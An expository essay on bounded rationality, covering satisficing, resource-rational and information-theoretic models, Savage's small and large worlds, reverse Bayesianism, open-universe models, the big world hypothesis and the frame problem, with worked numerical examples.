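Many sellers behave roughly as Simon described. Artinger and colleagues report a 2016 study of the online market for used cars, in which virtually every dealer started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. A standard economic model of the market matched the average price and the spread of prices, but it didn't predict how dealers changed their prices over time. Simon's rule predicted those changes and explained why a dealer may ask different prices for two almost identical cars: the cheaper one has been on sale for longer. Dealers with more competitors nearby, in more densely populated areas, cut their prices sooner, which makes sense because they can find out sooner that a car won't sell at its current price.

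A person's final choice often doesn't reveal how they made it. Someone who accepts an offer of 85 may have been waiting for anything above 80, or may have compared every offer and found it the highest. Caplin, Dean and Martin ran an experiment in 2011 to observe the search itself. Participants, who were paid according to their choices, had to work out the value of each option from a set of positive and negative numbers. They indicated which option they preferred at each moment, so the researchers could follow their changes of mind.

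Artinger and colleagues report that a satisficing model described the behaviour best. As participants examined the options, they moved from lower-valued to higher-valued ones, and stopped when they found one above their aspiration level. In experiments of this kind, people often miss the best option, but they generally choose the best of those they have looked at. Other experiments have found that people come close to the optimal stopping rule if they can learn from experience. A person may therefore follow a satisficing procedure and still get nearly optimal results, which is one reason behaviour alone has not settled the dispute.

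### Optimising with limited resources

Many economists accepted Simon's point about limits but kept maximisation, adding the costs of searching and thinking to the standard theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that, on this view, people are still utility maximisers once the theorist takes every constraint into account.

Cognitive scientists have developed a similar approach using ideas from AI. Richard Lewis, Andrew Howes and Satinder Singh proposed in 2014 that psychologists should treat behaviour as the output of a bounded-optimal program. A theorist specifies the environment, the person's goals and the limits of the mind, works out the best program under those conditions, and compares its behaviour with what people do. Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum argued in 2015 that this kind of "computational rationality" could provide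 a common framework for studying brains, minds and machines.

Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths presented the approach in 2020 as a general method called resource-rational analysis. The theorist first describes the problem a person has to solve, then assumes a set of possible mental operations and the resources each one uses. The theorist then looks for the strategy that best balances the quality of the result against the resources needed to reach it. If people don't behave as this strategy predicts, the theorist revises the assumptions and tries again.

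An essay on the website Edge points out that people regularly depart from the rules of probability and expected utility, yet are still our best examples of intelligent action in many areas. It suggests that psychologists may have been comparing them with the wrong standard.

### A formula for partly rational choice

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe limited deliberation with a single formula. Before thinking, an agent would choose option x with probability Q(x), its prior. Deliberation changes this probability to P(x). The further P moves from Q, the more information the agent has to process. The agent's choice probabilities are those that maximise

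Σₓ P(x) × U(x) − (1/β) × Σₓ P(x) × log[P(x)/Q(x)]

The first term is the expected utility and the second is the cost of the information. The number β determines how expensive deliberation is, with higher values making it cheaper. The solution is

P(x) = Q(x) × exp(β × U(x)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the probability of an option is proportional to its prior times exp(β × utility).

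Suppose there are two options, with utilities 1 and 0 and equal priors.

| β | Probability of choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| Very large | Almost 100% |

At β = 0 the agent acts on its prior without thinking, and at very high β it is almost perfectly rational. In between, it sometimes chooses the worse option because choosing the better one more reliably would increase the information penalty by more than it increased expected utility. At β = 1, always choosing the better option yields a utility of 1 minus a penalty of 0.69, for a net score of 0.31. Guessing has no penalty and scores 0.5, while choosing the better option 73 per cent of the time scores 0.62.

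The agent's choice also depends on its prior. If its prior probability of choosing the better option is 10 per cent, the probability rises to 23 per cent at β = 1 and 94 per cent at β = 5.

An agent can follow this rule without calculating Z or comparing all the options. It draws an option at random from its prior and accepts it with probability exp(β × (U − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws another. With the two options above and β = 1, it always accepts the better one when it draws it and accepts the worse one 37 per cent of the time, which produces the 73 per cent in the table. Ortega and colleagues call this satisficing. They compare it to searching a huge, disordered pile for a long straw, where the searcher can hardly do better than pick straws at random until one is long enough.

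They simulated the procedure with a million options whose utilities ranged from 0 to 1. An option picked at random had an average utility of a third. Under their formula, an agent with β = 10 examines about 19 options before accepting one, and gets an average utility of 0.89. Doubling β roughly doubles the number examined, to 39, but raises the average utility only to 0.95. Adding more options does not change the effort, as long as the proportions of good and bad ones stay the same.

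The agent therefore appears to satisfice, although a theorist can describe the same procedure as optimisation. The procedure requires a good estimate of U*. If the agent believes that the best option is worth 1.5 when it is worth 1, its choices will be the same on average, but at β = 10 it will examine about 2,800 options instead of 19. This is a milder version of the mistake made by the seller who holds out for 80. Ortega and colleagues also assume that one number, β, can represent every limit on the agent, whether of time, memory or attention.

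The same formula applies to the training of language models. Developers often train a model to score highly on a system that predicts human ratings, and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Ideally, the trained model would follow Ortega and colleagues' rule, with the original model as the prior and the predicted rating as the utility. A low β keeps the model close to its original behaviour, while a high β makes it favour highly rated outputs more strongly, including any that the system rates too highly by mistake.

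### Who does the optimising?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, one of the main developers of Simon's ideas, objects that optimising under constraints takes more computation than the full optimisation it is supposed to replace. To choose the best of 50 cars, a buyer needs to know what each car is worth. To work out the best time to stop looking, the buyer must also estimate the benefit of seeing more cars and the value of other uses of the time. Ortega and colleagues similarly object that metalevel rationality leads to a regress of deciding how to decide.

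Defenders reply that the analyst, not the agent, solves this problem. Economists have long used this argument, following Milton Friedman, who held that a theory may treat people as if they were maximising as long as it predicts their behaviour. In Ortega and colleagues' version, the agent pursues its goal until it unexpectedly runs out of time, then has to act on whatever it has found. An observer can describe the result as the best trade-off between gaining utility and limiting deliberation, though the agent never considered that trade-off.

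The reply meets the objection about computation, but Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy maximises. Describing a satisficer as an optimiser therefore explains nothing unless independent evidence supports the assumptions, as it does for bounded-optimal accounts of human error.

The reply also leaves open how the agent acquired such a good strategy. Evolution or learning may have found it, but that search has to be feasible too. Gigerenzer faces the same difficulty because he thinks the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules suited to different environments. Maria Otworowska, Iris van Rooij and colleagues proved in 2018 that adapting such a toolbox to its environment is intractable in general. The rules may be quick to use, but no efficient process is guaranteed to find a good set in every case. As with Bayesian networks,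 real environments may be easier than the worst case.

Simon did not treat satisficing and optimising under constraints as complete opposites. He wrote in 1955 that an agent might adjust its aspiration level rationally, and that comparing two decision procedures usually requires a broader standard that covers both. Two years later he still described people as satisficing "because they have not the wits to maximize", which makes satisficing sound like a poor substitute. Simon distinguished two senses of "rational" in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals in the given conditions, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. A seller who reasonably expects offers of up to 100 and holds out for 80 can be procedurally rational at first and still have chosen the wrong price.

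Artinger and colleagues suggest that the right standard depends on the problem. If the seller knows the probability of every offer and can do the calculation, the optimal rule is the proper benchmark, and a satisficer who falls short of it could have done better. If nobody can identify the best rule, they recommend testing the available rules against one another on new cases, where a simple rule may outperform a complicated one.

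### Satisficing as advice to designers

Russell credits Simon with recognising early that limited computation has to be part of a theory of rationality, but he finds no general prescriptive framework in satisficing. An engineer told that a taxi's route should be "good enough" still doesn't know how good that is, how long the taxi should search, or how quickly it should lower its standard. Bounded optimality answers all three questions in principle, because the right settings are those of the program that performs best. In the seller example, that means comparing the net returns in the table.

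But the comparison needs a probability for each column. If the seller is certain that offers go up to 100, holding out for 80 is better. If there is even a small chance that offers stop at 60, holding out forever has an unlimited expected cost, and the flexible rule is better. Russell's criticism is fair, but bounded optimality helps only a designer who has included the possibility that offers stop at 60.

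Engineers often combine satisficing with optimising when they cannot put all their goals on one scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, developers of machine-learning systems may optimise one measure and set minimum standards for the rest, for example by looking for the most accurate classifier whose run time and false-alarm rate stay within fixed limits. Mohamad Chehade and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2025. Their method steers a model, as it writes, towards the most helpful answer that meets a set standard on other criteria, such as harmlessness. This avoids having to decide how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of harm, but somebody still has to choose the standard. The method also treats an answer that only just meets the standard for harmlessness as no worse on that criterion than a far safer one.

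## Small worlds and large worlds: choosing when the possibilities are not listed

If offers for a house never exceed 60, an optimising seller who has not considered that possibility will wait for ever for 80. The seller has calculated correctly from an incomplete list of possibilities. The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected-utility theory its best-known foundation, saw this limit and restricted his own theory because of it.

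### Savage's omelette

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), describes every decision in terms of states, acts and consequences. A state specifies everything uncertain that matters to the choice. A consequence is what the person ends up with, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Briggs (2014), in *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, adds that the states must be mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, so exactly one is true.

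In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The table shows the three acts, with invented utilities in brackets.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (10) | No omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
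| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted (7) | Five-egg omelette (8) |

If p is the probability that the egg is good, breaking it straight into the bowl has an expected utility of 10p, using the saucer has 7 + 2p, and throwing the egg away has 8 − p. The cook should throw the egg away if p is below one third, use the saucer if p is between one third and seven eighths, and break the egg into the bowl if p is higher.

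Savage proved that anyone whose preferences between acts satisfy certain consistency axioms will choose as if maximising expected utility, for some set of probabilities and utilities. He did not assume that the cook starts with these numbers, but his proof does start from a table with every row and column already in place.

### Two proverbs

Savage summed up this way of deciding with the proverb "Look before you leap", and its opposite with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Someone who always looked before leaping would have to consider every possible plan for the rest of their life, in every possible state of the world, and choose one now. Savage thought this was ridiculous. His son, in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), quotes his remark that it is "utterly beyond our power" even to plan a picnic or play chess by this principle.

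Savage's solution was to apply the theory to an artificially small world. The cook considers one egg and three acts, and ignores the rest of the evening. The cook treats each consequence in the table as final, although each involves further uncertainty, such as whether the guests will want an omelette. Savage admitted that he could not say how to choose a suitable small world, and thought the choice might always be a matter of judgement and experience.

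In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore (2007) uses the proverbs to define the two kinds of world. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you cannot cross before you come to them. Binmore adds that Savage tried to develop quite different ideas for large worlds in the second half of Savage's own book, and that the few people who know of this attempt usually consider it a failure.

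### What consistency requires

Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, but not accurate. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) asks why anyone should value consistency so highly. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity conflict where they overlap, but they keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain.

Binmore answers that people can test their gut feelings by checking them for consistency. Suppose the cook feels 90 per cent sure that the egg is good. Stale eggs tend to float, so she asks herself what she would believe after putting it in water. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it would float. If it did, she would be 30 per cent sure that it is good, and if it sank, she would be 95 per cent sure. But these answers imply a present probability of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.82, not 0.9. She should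 use the saucer at 0.82 but the bowl at 0.9. She has to adjust her answers until they agree.

Binmore calls this process "massaging" and argues that Savage's theory depends on it, although the axioms leave it out. Savage himself revised his answers to a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais after learning they were inconsistent. Someone who has finished massaging has already decided how to respond to every piece of information that might arrive, so when they later use Bayes' rule to revise probabilities on new evidence, they are only carrying out that decision.

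Binmore thinks many economists and philosophers now skip this step and treat Bayesian decision theory as the only rational way to make any choice. He compares them to people who insist on using Euclid's geometry for a triangle that covers a large part of the Earth. The angles of a small triangle on the ground add up to almost exactly 180 degrees, but those of a huge one can add up to much more.

A Bayesian can reply that when the cook faces a new decision, she can always draw up another table and apply Savage's theory to that. This fits what Savage wrote about confining attention to small worlds, and it describes much of applied decision analysis. But someone still has to decide what goes into each new table, and the axioms do not help with that.

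### What more computing power can change

A world can be too large to examine in advance because there are too many possibilities, or because some of them are not listed. Chess has only the first problem. Its rules determine every position, so someone with enough computing power could examine them all. Savage used chess as an example of a task too big for his principle, whereas Binmore says that a game is a small world almost by definition. They differ because Savage's test is whether a person could do the work, while Binmore's is whether the rules specify all the possibilities.

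The work of massaging grows exponentially, as it does in chess, because each extra yes-or-no clue doubles the number of combinations the cook has to consider. A faster computer would help her get through them.

More computing power would not help if the right possibility were missing. A computer a million times faster would find the best act in the omelette table sooner, but it would be the same act. Binmore points out that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light might not simply add together. Newton would never have arrived at that possibility by doing more calculations with his own equations.

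AIXI's list of possibilities includes every computable environment, but no machine can run AIXI. A real machine can use extra computing power to generate new hypotheses, which may include the right one. It then needs a way to fit each new hypothesis into its existing beliefs.

### When an outcome has no probability

Economists and philosophers call this condition unawareness. An agent is unaware of an outcome if its model omits the outcome and so assigns it no probability, not even zero. A cook who gives a poisoned egg zero probability has thought of poison and ruled it out, whereas an unaware cook has not thought of it. Thinking of the falling aircraft door would not have changed the pedestrian's choice, but thinking of poison might change the cook's.

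Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the egg is good and 10 per cent sure that it is rotten. Breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 9, against 8.8 for the saucer and 7.1 for throwing it away, so she chooses the bowl. Then it occurs to her that an egg can look and smell fresh but carry salmonella. Using such an egg would make everyone ill, an outcome she values at −20, and breaking it into a saucer first would not reveal the salmonella. Throwing it away would still leave her with a five-egg omelette, worth 8.

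For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

To use the rule, the cook needs P(H), the probability she gave to a contaminated egg beforehand, but she never gave it one. Her old probabilities for "good" and "rotten" already add up to 1, so she has to lower at least one of them to make room, and the rule does not determine which one or by how much.

Her choice depends on q, the probability of contamination. Suppose she reduces the other two probabilities in proportion. Using the bowl is then worth 9 − 29q and throwing the egg away is worth 7.1 + 0.9q, so she should throw it away if q is more than about 6.4 per cent. In this case she could look up how often eggs carry salmonella and would find that q is tiny, but there is no such record for a truly new outcome.

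### Reverse Bayesianism

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation in 2013, in a paper called *"Reverse Bayesianism"*. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the old ones should keep their relative probabilities. If s and t are two states on the old list,

P_new(s) / P_new(t) = P_old(s) / P_old(t)

The cook thought the egg was nine times as likely to be good as rotten, so she should keep that ratio. If she gives contamination 5 per cent, good falls to 85.5 per cent and rotten to 9.5 per cent.

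Karni and Vierø's rule gets its name because it reverses what Bayes' rule does when someone eliminates a possibility. If the cook later learns that the egg is not contaminated, Bayes' rule scales the other two probabilities back up in proportion, to 90 and 10 per cent.

They derive the rule from axioms about preferences, as Savage did with his own theory, and build the states from acts and consequences. For example, a machine with two buttons, each of which may produce a prize or nothing, has four states, one for each combination of results. If the user discovers that either button may also give an electric shock, there are nine states, five of them new. The rule fixes the relative probabilities of the original four but not the total probability of the new five, just as it leaves the cook's q undetermined.

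In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson accept that the rule is compelling under its supporters' assumptions, but deny that it is a general requirement of rationality. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. This suggestion makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

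Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. At first you give an affair 80 per cent and friendship 20 per cent. After hearing about the party, you have three possibilities:

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Affair | 80% | 40% |
| Friendship, no party | 20% | 10% |
| Friendship and a party | Not considered | 50% |

An affair is still four times as likely as friendship without a party, so the rule holds if the old idea of "friendship" corresponds to the second row alone. If it corresponds to the second and third rows together, you have broken the rule, because friendship has gone from a quarter as likely as an affair to one and a half times as likely. Steele and Stefánsson argue that growing awareness blurs the boundary between old and new beliefs in this way, so there is no general sense in which someone can keep the old ones unchanged.

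Binmore asked whether a person could sensibly reverse their view about which of two events is more likely when their list of states changes. This example suggests that they could. A defender of reverse Bayesianism can say that you became aware of the party and, at the same time, received evidence from a friend who thought it worth mentioning. The rule would apply only to the change in awareness. That defence saves the rule but makes it harder to use, because new ideas seldom arrive without some evidence for or against the old ones. The cook can reasonably keep her ratio of nine to one only after judging that salmonella has no bearing on whether eggs go rotten.

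### Fourteen portfolio models and an equal split

Even a complete list is not enough if the agent has to estimate the probabilities from limited data. In Harry Markowitz's standard theory of investment, for example, an investor chooses how much of each asset to hold by weighing expected return against risk. The investor must estimate an expected return and a variance for each asset, and a covariance for each pair, which measures how they move together. That makes 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The investor can avoid these estimates by putting the same amount of money into each asset.

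In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 optimising models against the equal split on seven sets of data. Many of the models were designed to cope with estimation error. The researchers used past returns to estimate each model's inputs, then measured how the resulting portfolio performed on later returns. None of the 14 consistently beat the equal split on a measure that adjusts the return for risk, on the amount of trading required, or on the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above a safe investment by the variability of that return.

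DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that, with figures typical of the American stock market, optimisation would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns to beat the equal split with 25 assets. With 50 assets, it would need about 6,000 months (500 years).

Average returns are particularly hard to estimate. If an asset's monthly return has a standard deviation of, say, 5 percentage points, ten years of data give an estimate of its average with a standard error of about 0.46 points. Two assets whose true averages differ by 0.2 points a month could easily be ranked in the wrong order, and the optimiser would then allocate more to the worse one. With 3,000 months of data, the standard error falls to about 0.09 points.

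Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the problem lay in the inputs. Estimating expected returns from short, recent samples can produce figures too implausible for any sensible investor to use. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer samples, or simple but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually beat the equal split on later data.

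Both results can be right. DeMiguel and colleagues showed that optimising does not reliably help when the estimates it uses are poor, and Kritzman and colleagues showed that modest background knowledge can be enough to make it worthwhile. Anyone who cites the first study as proof that simple rules beat optimisation should also mention the second.

The study tests estimation error, which is only one part of the large-world problem. Every strategy had the same complete list of assets, and every outcome was a return that the models could represent. Even the equal split needs that list, since an investor cannot divide money equally among an unknown number of assets. The results therefore give no evidence about how to act when a new kind of outcome appears.

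### A place on the list for "something else"

The simplest remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis that covers everything else. Savage defended this idea at a discussion held in London in July 1959 and published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962). The statistician George Barnard asked whether it matters that a Bayesian must list every hypothesis. According to the transcript on the website Error Statistics, Savage replied that one can always complete the list by "tacking on a catch-all 'something else'". He thought the catch-all's probability was usually very small, but conceded that the probability of any particular observation, given "something else", was likely to be especially vague.

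That vagueness can make the result almost useless. Suppose the automated taxi finds the traffic ahead at a standstill and assigns a probability of 70 per cent to a jam, 25 per cent to a red light and 5 per cent to "something else". Then its microphones pick up a brass band, which it would have a 1 per cent chance of hearing in a jam or at a red light. If the chance of hearing a band given "something else" is also 1 per cent, the probability of the catch-all stays at 5 per cent. If that chance is 50 per cent, the probability of the catch-all rises to 72 per cent. The taxi has no basis for choosing between 1 and 50 per cent without thinking of something specific, such as a parade.

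A rise in the probability of the catch-all can still be a useful warning. The taxi might slow down or call a human operator once "something else" passes 20 per cent. But it cannot calculate the expected utility of driving on, because "something else" does not specify what would happen. Karni and Vierø addressed this in a 2017 paper on "awareness of unawareness", in which agents assign a utility to consequences they cannot yet describe. That utility represents an attitude to the unknown, such as fear or curiosity, and each agent is free to choose its own.

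### Models with an unknown number of objects

Russell and his colleagues developed a more specific remedy, the open-universe probability model, which does not fix the number of objects in advance. An ordinary Bayesian network has a fixed set of variables, so its designer must know beforehand how many cars or people there are. In 2005 Brian Milch, Russell and colleagues introduced BLOG, a programming language for writing open-universe models. The designer specifies which types of object may exist, how probable each number of them is, what properties they may have, and how they produce observations. The program then works out how many objects there are and which observations come from the same object.

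The paper's introductory example, simplified here with easier numbers, is an urn with an unknown number of balls. The probability that the urn holds n balls is 1/2^n, so it holds one ball with probability 50 per cent, two with probability 25 per cent, and so on without limit. Each ball is equally likely to be blue or green. You draw a ball, put it back and draw again.

You can calculate whether two draws probably produced the same ball, and how many balls the urn probably holds, without listing the balls in advance. Before you look at the colours, the chance that both draws produce the same ball is 69 per cent. If both are blue, it rises to 82 per cent, and the probability that the urn holds only one ball rises from 50 to 59 per cent. If one is blue and the other green, the urn must hold at least two balls, and the probability that it holds exactly two is 41 per cent.

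Nimar Arora, Russell and Erik Sudderth (2013) used the same approach to detect earthquakes and nuclear explosions from a worldwide network of seismic stations. Nobody knows beforehand how many events have occurred or which signals belong to which event. Their system, NET-VISA, missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the system then used to monitor the nuclear test ban, and it found some that human analysts had overlooked. In 2014 Siddharth Srivastava, Russell and colleagues extended open-universe models to agents that must also choose actions.

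Open-universe models don't require the designer to list every object, but they do require a list of the types of object. If you pull a beetle out of the urn, the model has no probability for it, because the designer mentioned only balls. The designer could add a type called "thing", with unspecified properties, but that would bring back the vagueness of "something else". They therefore work well when an agent knows what kinds of thing to expect but not how many or which ones.

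### The big world hypothesis

Other researchers have given up looking for one complete model. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, set out the "big world hypothesis" in 2024. In a summary of an earlier talk by Javed, the Canadian institute Amii (2023) describes it as the claim that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Even with infinite data, such an agent could not store the best action for every situation. Javed's main conclusion was that algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning are a promising response.

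A taxi that can store only one district's road layout does best to load each district's layout on entering and discard the previous one. Any fixed choice of what to remember would fail in some districts. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describe the agent's task as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information.

Many standard tests are not like this. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Atari games popular in AI research need only 128 bytes of working memory and 4 kilobytes of program storage. The network that learned to play them in 2015 had 1.7 million adjustable numbers.

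Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that bigger computers cannot end the problem, because the agent is part of its environment. They model the agent and environment as one computation, in which the agent occupies a finite region of an infinite space, so the environment is always larger than the agent, however much the agent grows.

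They also prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal, but this result depends on the objective they chose. Their measure, "interactivity", rewards behaviour that a learning predictor can predict better than a frozen copy can. If the predictor stops learning, the two are identical and the score is zero. The theorem describes an agent whose goal already requires it to keep learning, so it does not show that a taxi or a vacuum cleaner would perform worse if it stopped learning.

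Never forgetting is not always best either. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) compare a learner that trains on all its past tasks with one that starts afresh on each new task. The first starts with an advantage, but outdated experience may leave it with a lasting error. The second makes more errors at first because it learns from scratch, but then it fits the new task properly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that starting afresh adds 30 units of error in total, while outdated experience adds 0.2 at every step. Keeping the past is then better for tasks shorter than 150 steps and worse for longer ones, a threshold the paper calls the critical task duration. When the tasks drifted gradually, a learner that used only a window of recent tasks did better than either extreme. If the future resembles the past, a learner should keep everything it can, and Lanzillota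 and colleagues do not conclude that forgetting is good in general.

### Foraging for mushrooms

Tang and colleagues built Forager to test how well agents keep adapting. The agent moves around a grid and collects mushrooms, but sees only a small area around itself. One experiment had two regions with purple and orange mushrooms, and the rewards changed every 250,000 steps on a schedule hidden from the agent.

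| Rewards | Purple, top | Orange, top | Purple, bottom | Orange, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | +4 | −2 | −8 | −14 |
| After a switch | −14 | −8 | −2 | +4 |

An agent should first collect the purple mushrooms at the top and later move to the orange ones at the bottom. Tang and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement-learning methods, DQN and PPO, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Both did much worse than a search program that was given every mushroom's location and value. PPO also got worse with each switch, because its network gradually lost the ability to learn.

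To test whether the agents still depended on learning, Tang and colleagues froze them after five million steps, halfway through the experiment. Both agents did worse, and each could collect mushrooms effectively only in the region it had been using when they froze it.

Memory made a large difference. A version of PPO with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, performed almost as well as the search program. An agent with a good enough memory could in principle learn the schedule and no longer need to change its network. This agent's performance also dropped sharply when its network was frozen, which shows that it had not reached that point.

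The experiment only partly supports the big world hypothesis. Tang and colleagues designed the rewards so that an agent without memory would have to keep relearning, and it did. The experiment does not show how many real tasks are like this. The agents also had a fixed set of four moves and a fixed code for each colour, so they never encountered anything they could not represent.

A harder version comes closer to a large world. Once the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of a species, the species dies out and another replaces it, with a new colour and new rewards. Every version of PPO that Tang and colleagues tried stopped improving early and performed worse than the search programs for the rest of the ten million steps.

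An agent that keeps adapting has an advantage over Savage's cook because it does not need a list of everything that might happen. But it usually discovers that a mushroom has become harmful by eating it. In Forager the agent loses a few points and can eat another mushroom a moment later. A cook who learns about salmonella from its effects learns only after serving the omelette. Tang and colleagues suggest that memory could help an agent anticipate a switch before eating anything harmful, but this works only for changes that resemble ones the agent has met before.

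## Relevance and planning in informal situations

In an informal situation, nobody has yet defined the problem. There is no agreed list of facts to consider or actions to compare, and no fixed point at which planning should end. The agent has to pick out the relevant facts itself and decide how much of its future to plan at once. The cook who thinks of salmonella adds a column for it to her decision table, but it never occurs to her to add one for the colour of the kitchen walls. She has set aside almost everything about the kitchen before she starts to calculate.

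### Dennett's robots

In his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, Daniel Dennett imagines a robot called R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along with the battery.

The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of an action before taking it. It proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, but the bomb goes off as it is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The next model, R2D1, has to separate the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of consequences to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off again.

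R2D1 fails because it has to examine each fact before ignoring it. If each check takes a millisecond, it can dismiss 600,000 facts in ten minutes, but there are always more to check, such as that the wagon will be further from the window or nearer the door. A faster processor would let it check more facts, but it would still never finish. The robot needs a way to leave most facts unexamined, as people seem to do when they notice the bomb and never think about the walls.

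### A narrower problem with accepted solutions

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term "frame problem" in 1969 for a smaller difficulty. A program that reasons in logic needs statements about what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Without the second kind, it cannot conclude that a room's walls are still white after a wagon moves. With 50 actions and 200 changeable facts, the designer might have to write nearly 10,000 statements, almost all of them about facts that an action doesn't change.

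Raymond Reiter published a compact solution in 1991. It uses one statement for each fact: the fact holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it held before and the action did not make it false. This reduces the 10,000 statements in the example to 200.

Another approach is to assume that facts persist unless something changes them. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1986 that a simple version of this rule fails. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a turkey. The rule allows the expected ending, but it equally allows one in which the gun becomes unloaded for no reason during the wait and the turkey lives. The philosopher John Pollock explains the idea behind most later solutions in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (2003). The program works through the actions in order, carrying the changes forward in time.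 Nothing unloads the gun during the wait, so it is still loaded when the person fires it.

These methods would save R1 if its designer had written that anything on a wagon moves with the wagon. But they do not determine which facts the designer should write down, or which consequences the robot should derive before the bomb explodes. Dennett's robots illustrate this wider problem, which has no comparable solution.

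### Skilled coping

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later works that people do not sort through facts in this way. A learner driver may follow a rule about when to change gear, but an experienced driver coming to a wet bend simply slows down, because it looks like a bend to slow down for. Dreyfus called this ability skilled coping.

He and his brother Stuart tested the idea on a chess master, Julio Kaplan, who had to add numbers he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the addition left him little chance to analyse the positions consciously.

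Dreyfus also used a regress argument. A rule about braking on wet bends has exceptions, such as when a lorry is close behind. A driver who relied on rules would need another one to recognise when an exception applies, and that rule would have exceptions too. At some point the driver must respond without consulting a rule.

The chess experiment suggests that experts can do without conscious calculation, but it does not show what their brains do instead. Drivers cannot explain how they judge distance, yet vision scientists often describe that judgement as a computation. Dreyfus mainly criticised the AI of his time, which relied on explicit facts and rules, and his criticism has held up well. He was more cautious in criticising neural networks, which learn from examples, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs.

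### Relevance before reasoning

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the criticism to every kind of algorithm, including neural networks. They claim that all organisms, even bacteria, can do something that no algorithm can fully capture. Their argument has seven steps:

1. An organism's surroundings have an indefinite number of features that might matter, and nobody can list them in advance.
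2. Relevant features have no property in common that would identify them. What is relevant depends on the organism's goals and situation.
3. An agent can apply a rule only after it has framed its problem, which means settling on a goal, a set of actions and the features to consider.
4. An algorithm works inside a frame that a programmer has supplied, directly or indirectly. If another algorithm chooses the frame, it needs a frame of its own, and so on without end.
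5. No algorithm can therefore completely capture how an agent picks out what is relevant.
6. Organisms do pick out what is relevant.
7. This ability, and with it agency and cognition, is therefore not fundamentally computational.

The third step also applies to the simple rules that Simon and Gigerenzer describe. A simple rule works well only in the right surroundings, and an agent can recognise those surroundings only if it has already noticed the relevant features. Simon's house seller, for example, must first notice that offers in her market arrive one at a time.

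### From "not formalised" to "not computable"

The weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth, because whether someone has formalised a task does not determine whether a program can do it. The halting problem has an exact definition, yet no program can solve it. Programs can recognise cats in photographs, although nobody has written down an exact definition of what a cat looks like. Their designers formalised only the input, a grid of numbers, and a method of learning from examples.

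Jaeger and colleagues answer that a learning program still has a frame, even if the programmer supplied it only indirectly. This is true, since a program that takes in photographs cannot detect smells. But organisms have inherited frames too. In the paper's example, a bacterium swims towards food and away from poison by an "evolved automatism" with few alternatives, using sensors and responses that evolution supplied. If an inherited frame does not disqualify the bacterium, we need a further reason why a programmed frame should disqualify a machine.

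The regress shows that an agent cannot settle every question of relevance by reasoning about it beforehand. Something has to select features without first deliberating about how to select them. A program can do this by running, just as Russell's agent avoids the regress of deciding how to decide. The regress is therefore no reason to think that whatever ends it must be non-computational.

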